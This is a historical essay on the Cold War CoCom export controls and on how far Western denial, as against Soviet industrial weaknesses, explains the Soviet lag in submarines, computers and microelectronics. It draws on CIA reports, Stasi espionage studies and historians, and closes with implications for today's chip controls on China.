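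These are estimates of what an American response might cost, and they don't measure how much the machines changed Soviet submarines. Some people involved also wanted the spending for its own sake. The CIA analyst recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for much more money for submarines and anti-submarine technology.

The machines' effect on Soviet submarine noise is also disputed. In September 1987 Toshiba published a report in which its employees said they had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union when they installed their own in 1983. An American official replied in the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba* that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By March 1988, however, American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the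 sale. According to Wrubel, they had also blamed the nine-axis machines at first, then decided that the five-axis ones had made the propellers.

The dates suggest that Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines arrived. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines came into use during 1984. The Victor III submarines had already surprised the US Navy with their quietness in the late 1970s, according to the National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy*, a popular account that gives part of the credit to Walker's secrets. Submarines' machinery and hulls also make noise, which better propellers cannot fix. The machines probably helped a quietening programme that was already under way. The sale was a serious failure of enforcement, but nobody has shown that it did $30 billion of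 damage.

### Why factories made poor use of what they got

In a 1985 essay on Soviet assimilation that Wrubel cites, the British economist Philip Hanson treated technology as knowledge, as the Bucy report had. A factory could therefore own a Western machine and still lack the technology. Soviet industry often failed to absorb the technology it acquired, which means putting it into working production and spreading it through the economy.

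This could happen even when the foreign supplier was willing, as it did at a factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes how a Japanese company built a turnkey plant there to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on a grid of wires. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, with documents detailed enough to build copies of it. The plant's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, higher than that of similar plants in Japan. In its first eighteen months it made fewer than 8 million bits (about one megabyte), less than 5 percent of the 180 million its rated capacity allowed.

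The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor-quality Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese equipment. CoCom could hardly have caused this failure, since the plant had arrived complete. The Soviet Union had also bought the technology for plated-wire memory, which its Japanese supplier stopped making in the year it delivered the factory.

Soviet materials were bad partly because plants concentrated on meeting output quotas, frequently at the expense of quality, and customers who received poor metal could not easily switch suppliers. Quotas also discouraged managers from installing new equipment. A new production line can reduce output while workers learn to use it, and a manager who missed the current target could get into trouble. The National Academies panel found that managers often ignored orders to innovate for this reason. The rewards for success were too small to justify the risk. By the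 mid-1980s the government had reportedly begun to lower quotas temporarily at plants that introduced new processes.

Secrecy also kept researchers from knowing much about one another's work, so they duplicated it and missed errors that outside reviewers might have caught. Design institutes were separate from factories and sometimes had to redesign a product because the factory could not make it.

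Ministries also competed to build the same machines. The instrument-making ministry produced most Soviet minicomputers, using chips from the electronics ministry. The CIA expected serious conflict when the electronics ministry decided to make and sell its own minicomputers, because it would be competing with a customer that depended on it for parts.

Copying a product did not avoid these problems. The panel pointed out that a chip's visible features reveal little about the manufacturing process, which is the difficult part. American companies needed a lot of time and care to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the process. Small production runs also held Soviet manufacturers back. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Large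 runs quickly expose the faulty steps in a process, so Soviet manufacturers had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

Export controls probably also made foreign technology harder to absorb. A company that sells directly to the buyer can train the buyer's workers and repair the machines, as Toshiba and Kongsberg did under their illegal contracts. A buyer who gets a machine through front companies will often have to manage without this help. But Yerevan had the supplier's help and still performed badly, so better access to suppliers would not have been enough by itself.

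### Where acquisition paid off

The Soviet military avoided many of these difficulties because it had first claim on money, scientists and the best domestic technology. The CIA believed that high-priority projects had enough computers as long as they needed only small numbers. Other users faced shortages. A factory that failed by commercial standards could still be useful to the armed forces. Plated-wire memory keeps its data without power and resists radiation, and the United States had used it in missile guidance computers. The CIA thought it reasonable to expect the Soviet Union to use its own plated-wire memory in rugged mobile equipment, where even Yerevan's small output might have been valuable.

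The clearest gains came from information that weapons designers could use directly. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development and 35 million rubles. Their engineers based new radars on the documents, which let Soviet fighters find and attack aircraft flying below them. Even if the estimate is too high, the benefit was substantial, and it came through a channel that CoCom did not control. According to the white paper, Western technology made Soviet weapons more sophisticated, but the basic time needed to bring advanced weapons into service stayed about the same.

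Some production equipment also had a large effect even in small numbers, because a few machines can help a country make large quantities of something else. The panel called this "keystone" equipment and thought that losing a few units of most other products would have little military significance. In one example from the white paper, Soviet industry acquired a complete set of machinery for making printed circuit boards and copied it for eleven production lines serving the missile, armour and radar industries. It also obtained an American machine for testing memory chips and copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work.

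Bryant Grinder's sale of ball-bearing grinders, which the Nixon administration approved, is a more doubtful case. Critics argued that the precision bearings the grinders produced improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Others replied that the Soviet Union could have bought similar grinders elsewhere. The panel said only that such grinders had been "cited as an example" of keystone equipment, and did not assess their effect on Soviet weapons. Because the sale was legal, it raises a question about what CoCom's members chose to permit, not how well they enforced the rules.

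The Soviet Union also benefited from copying chips, at least while they were simple. According to the white paper, Soviet weapons had used copies of a family of Texas Instruments logic chips since the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that it kept part of the model number, but in March 1985 the CIA still had no evidence that any particular military system used a Soviet microprocessor. The white paper predicted that copying would become much slower as chips grew more complex.

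### Evidence from East German espionage

Most evidence on absorption consists of individual cases or officials' own estimates. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) measures the effect of spying across a whole economy, using records from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The Stasi's database listed 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords in each entry to assign the information to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether sectors that received more of it later caught up with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

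Glitz and Meyersson found that these sectors did catch up, after controlling for patent applications and each sector's initial gap. Because the Stasi might have sent its spies into industries that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson also made an estimate using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and another based on what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate.

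*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) estimates that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 working paper gave a smaller average effect, so the exact size depends on the method of calculation. Relatively few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, which fits the Soviet evidence that a small share of acquisitions mattered most. The effect was especially large in electronics, where the working paper put West Germany's productivity lead at 416 percent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage.

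The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from Stasi files that the programme ultimately failed, because secrecy stifled science and East Germany put its resources into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out the country's own research, but their estimates suggest that the gains were larger than this loss. Central planning therefore did not prevent East Germany from benefiting from stolen technology.

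The result does not apply directly to the Soviet Union. East German spies worked in a neighbouring country that spoke their language, and the information they gathered was more useful in sectors that were already closer to West German productivity. Soviet industry may have been less able to use similar material. The study also measures productivity across industry, whereas the Soviet commission collected mainly for weapons. Finally, the study compares East Germany with a hypothetical East Germany that did not spy, but measuring CoCom's effect requires a comparison with one that could buy freely. Espionage could have been very valuable and still have been a poor substitute for the machines, training and spare parts that open trade would have brought.

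## How much of the computing lag came from denial

The Soviet Union stayed behind the West in computing despite stealing, smuggling and legally buying Western technology. In March 1985 the CIA judged that the United States led in every kind of general-purpose computer technology and that its lead would grow. The hardest question about CoCom is how much of that lead came from denial, the West's refusal to sell.

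### The size of the lag

The table gives the CIA's estimates. The figure for supercomputers comes from the agency's dates. An American company delivered its first supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet one before 1985.

| Technology | American lead in late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Magnetic-core memory | about 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
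| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | 10 years or more |

Magnetic tape was worse still. The best tape drives in the Soviet bloc matched equipment that IBM had first released eighteen years earlier.

For hardware, the CIA mostly compared the years in which each country first delivered civilian products that did the same job. By this method, a country has caught up once it delivers a single machine, even if it makes few of them and they often break down. Soviet officials hoped to build 1,000 of their main minicomputers a year by 1982. Most of these were copies of the PDP-11, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, which had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981. For mainframes, the CIA thought that quantity, quality and value for money put ordinary Soviet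 users about four years further behind than the delivery dates suggested, which makes the lag eleven or twelve years.

The Soviet Union already trailed the United States in computer production by 1970. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet factories made about 800 computers that year and American factories made about 16,000.

The lag in computers did not always weaken Soviet weapons to the same degree. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers where American ones carried one, because Soviet components were less reliable. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computers as a whole.

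### What Soviet leaders chose

In its key judgments, the CIA listed only domestic Soviet causes for the computing lag, not export controls. Most were problems with planning, quotas and secrecy, but the list also included officials' fear that people might use computers for "antirevolutionary activity". The agency attributed the lag in microelectronics to similar causes.

That omission is significant because the CIA followed Soviet acquisitions closely and had no obvious reason to play down the embargo. But the agency did not conclude that controls had no effect. It expected future Soviet progress to depend heavily on getting Western and Japanese hardware and software, legally or otherwise. Given that dependence, refusals to sell presumably did the Soviet Union some harm.

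The American computing specialist Seymour Goodman makes the fullest case that the lag had Soviet causes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). He begins with the Soviet Union's strong start. In 1951 its engineers completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after Britain's first. In 1953 it became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

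American companies then found that businesses would buy digital computers for payrolls and records. The Soviet Union had no comparable office machine industry. Its engineers leaned towards analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages or currents, because these suited the scientific calculations they mostly wanted to do. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. CoCom had begun to control computers in 1958, so the timing is consistent with denial as a cause of the lag as well as with Soviet choices.

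Goodman's evidence about priorities is more useful. The Soviet military could get resources for almost anything it wanted, and the secrets of the transistor had spread quickly through the West. Yet the military's main computer, the M-20, had no transistorised successor until late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models in about fifteen years, while IBM made more than 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman concluded that "there must have been a conscious policy decision" not to do better. He inferred this from what the military could have demanded, without documents recording such a decision, but the inference is reasonable.

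He also argued that the Soviet Union chose its isolation. Other industrial countries that fell behind the United States let in American companies, products and ideas. Soviet leaders did not, because they wanted an independent industry. They also restricted their specialists' travel, which blocked the personal contact through which engineers learn most. CoCom would have limited a closer relationship, but Soviet organisations did not fully use even the contacts and literature open to them.

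### The decision to copy IBM

In the 1960s Soviet planners began to want computers for running the economy, and they needed a family of compatible machines so that an enterprise could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to keeping records. Goodman doubted that factories made more than 1,000 of them between 1965 and 1972, whereas IBM had built over 35,000 of its rival System/360 machines by 1970.

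The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies therefore based their next family, called Ryad, on the System/360. They chose it mainly for its software, which had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars and which Ryad machines would be able to run. Their engineers reproduced the way the IBM machines worked, using their own components. This took about as long as IBM had taken to develop the original, and the results were less reliable, but Goodman considered Ryad a large advance on earlier Soviet computers.

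The historian Chris Miller takes a harsher view of copying in *Chip War* (2022). According to Lind and Mastanduno, he argues that the Soviet strategy of copying American chips "condemned them to backwardness" because the industry moved so fast. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to work out how an American microprocessor was made, and by the time a factory could produce the copy, American companies would be selling something better. Copying continued into the Soviet Union's last years. *The Princeton Collection* (2001), a CIA index of declassified reports, lists one from June 1989 entitled *Soviet Bloc Computers: Direct Descendants of Western Technology*.

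But copying does not always have this result. Goodman points out that Japanese companies also copied IBM's designs, more successfully than anyone else. They hoped to take customers from IBM, so they had a reason to improve on what they copied, while a Soviet manufacturer had assigned customers and a production quota. Miller was writing about chips and Goodman about whole computers, but the comparison suggests that the problem was less the copying than the weak pressure to improve on the copied designs.

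### Whether Western controls shaped Soviet policy

In her thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy, and that the two together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. She thus disputes the assumption in the argument so far that Soviet leaders decided policy for themselves.

Cappiello's main example is a 1967 resolution in which the Soviet leadership made importing foreign computers part of a plan to expand production. It also diverted resources from Soviet designers to copying Western models. The resolution came within months of the American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and she sees the two decisions as connected. In her account, the embargo did the most damage when the West relaxed it, because the prospect of buying technology tempted the Soviet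 Union to give up its own research, which left it dependent on rivals who could decide how much to sell.

Goodman's chronology makes it hard to accept that the American decision fully explains why Soviet planners imitated IBM. Soviet engineers began work in 1966–67 on computers that used the System/360's instruction set, and East Germany was already pursuing the same approach. The Ural-10 had probably followed an earlier IBM series. Soviet planners were therefore imitating IBM before the American decision could have influenced them, though it may have encouraged them to go further. The case for a causal link depends heavily on how quickly one event followed the other.

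It is also unclear whether Soviet designers would have done better if the government had kept supporting them. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of the two paths "we chose the wrong one". His opinion deserves attention, but the Ural-10 is poor evidence for the other path.

Despite these objections, Cappiello is right on the broader point that Soviet policy was partly a response to Western policy, since Soviet planners took account of what the West might sell. A government that expects an embargo also has a reason to want an independent industry, even an inferior one. Some of the isolation that Goodman attributes to Soviet choice may therefore have been an indirect effect of the controls.

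### Estimates of what the controls added

Few people have tried to estimate how much the controls contributed to the lag. Philip Hanson concluded in *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations* (1981) that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress, but he did not estimate the delay in years. Lind and Mastanduno call his study authoritative.

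In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He had directed the Defense Department's export control work, so he was judging a policy he had helped to run. If the controls only contributed to that lead, their own effect was smaller than the lead itself.

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01) that the Soviet Union suffered from its exclusion from global production, as Western companies increasingly spread research and manufacturing across borders. That exclusion was a larger handicap than the lack of any product on CoCom's list, and it probably grew during the 1980s. But CoCom was only one of its causes, because a planned economy that restricted foreign ownership and travel would have struggled to join those networks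 anyway.

Official estimates seem to conflict on whether the lag was shrinking. The Defense Department claimed in 1985 that Soviet acquisitions had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. Two years later the National Academies panel found that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap.

Both could be right, because microelectronics is one field and the panel averaged over many. The CIA's estimate of four to six years for microprocessors also agrees with the Pentagon's later figure. The claim about what caused the improvement is weaker, because the Soviet Union's own investment may also have helped shrink the West's lead. If the claim is correct, equipment that got past the embargo advanced Soviet microelectronics by about six years. Denial would then have been very valuable in this field,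 but the West was failing to achieve it.

The panel thought an influx of Western technology was unlikely to narrow the gap substantially as long as the West kept innovating quickly. It even suggested that relying on acquired technology, much of it outdated, might have widened the lag, particularly in computing.

The Soviet lag in software is evidence against denial as the main cause of the computing lag. If denial had been the main cause, the Soviet Union should have lagged least in the technologies that the West was least able to control, and software was almost impossible to control. The CIA noted that a novice could duplicate a program from a single copy, and Goodman thought there was no effective way to keep IBM's software from the Soviet bloc. Yet the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in building large software systems, about the same as in much of its hardware. This is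 only a rough test, because poor hardware was one reason for poor software, and the West did control hardware.

Bulgaria began making a 200-megabyte disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own, although both countries were under the embargo and Bulgaria had started with the weakest industry of Ryad's original partners. Soviet help or better contacts with the West may explain some of Bulgaria's success, but here too the embargo alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union was later.

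The case that denial caused the lag is strongest for supercomputers. The National Academies panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive products made in small quantities, and gave supercomputers as its example. The leading American maker, Cray Research, delivered an average of seven a year between 1976 and 1984, few enough to keep track of. The most promising Soviet project, the Elbrus-2, had produced no machines by September 1983.

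The lack of very fast computers probably had military consequences. The CIA could "speculate with reasonable confidence" that it had led the Soviet Union to cancel, delay or scale down some military systems. The agency expected serious effects on missile defence and on command systems that handled large amounts of data. Soviet scientists also complained that the lack held back their work in physics and chemistry. The embargo stopped the Soviet Union from buying a supercomputer to make up for its own failure to build one.

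### How poor absorption changed the value of denial

Soviet industry's difficulty in absorbing technology made some parts of the embargo less important and others more so. Goodman wrote that by 1979 the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could adequately support. A Ryad computer at one agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran for three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen, because it overheated in a room without air conditioning. A few more imported machines would have done little to help users like these.

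Complete plants and detailed production know-how could supply what Soviet industry was worst at providing for itself. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union could narrow a particular gap "at least temporarily" if it obtained either. A more capable industry could have worked out much of this know-how from a sample product, so Soviet weakness made it more worthwhile to deny the means of production, which was the Bucy report's central recommendation.

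This argument has two limits. Even a complete factory could fail, as the plant at Yerevan did. A factory that works raises an industry to a certain level but doesn't make it improve any faster afterwards. The CIA expected the American lead to grow by one to three years by 1986, or at least half a year annually. If a new plant closed a four-year gap and the lead then grew at that minimum rate, the gap would return in eight years. Eight years is still a long time in an arms race, so the sale could be well worth refusing.

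Supercomputers are an exception to the emphasis on know-how, because denying the finished product made good sense. A weapons laboratory could use a supercomputer without being able to build one, and Soviet military laboratories were the users best able to maintain an imported machine.

Export denial and the unreformed Soviet economy affected each other, so nobody can divide the lag cleanly between them. Suppose, for illustration, that open trade alone would have cut a ten-year lag to eight years, economic reform alone would have cut it to seven, and both together would have cut it to two. Open trade would then have reduced the lag by two years without reform and by five years with it. Historians who agree on every fact could therefore attribute either two or five years of the lag to CoCom.

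### What students of CoCom infer for China

Lind and Mastanduno think the controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China will achieve less than CoCom did. In their view, the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese firms are absorbing banned technology and innovating with it. They add that a country can be a dangerous military rival without having the most advanced chips, as the Soviet Union was.

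Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favorably in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, saying that it "worked" for all intents and purposes. But they don't estimate its effect, and much of their evidence concerns Soviet waste. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. They argue that China is trying to coordinate its buyers better, can recruit foreign experts and can retaliate through its control of rare earth minerals. They conclude that controls on China need enforcement by many countries and a way to track chips after sale, and that even then expectations should be modest.

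The Soviet record supports the warning that China is a different kind of target, but it does not show that denial must matter less there. An industry that absorbs technology well gets more out of each machine it obtains, so it initially loses more when it is refused one. It can probably also develop substitutes sooner. Soviet computing is a poor guide to which effect is larger, because Soviet industry was seldom good at absorbing technology or developing substitutes.
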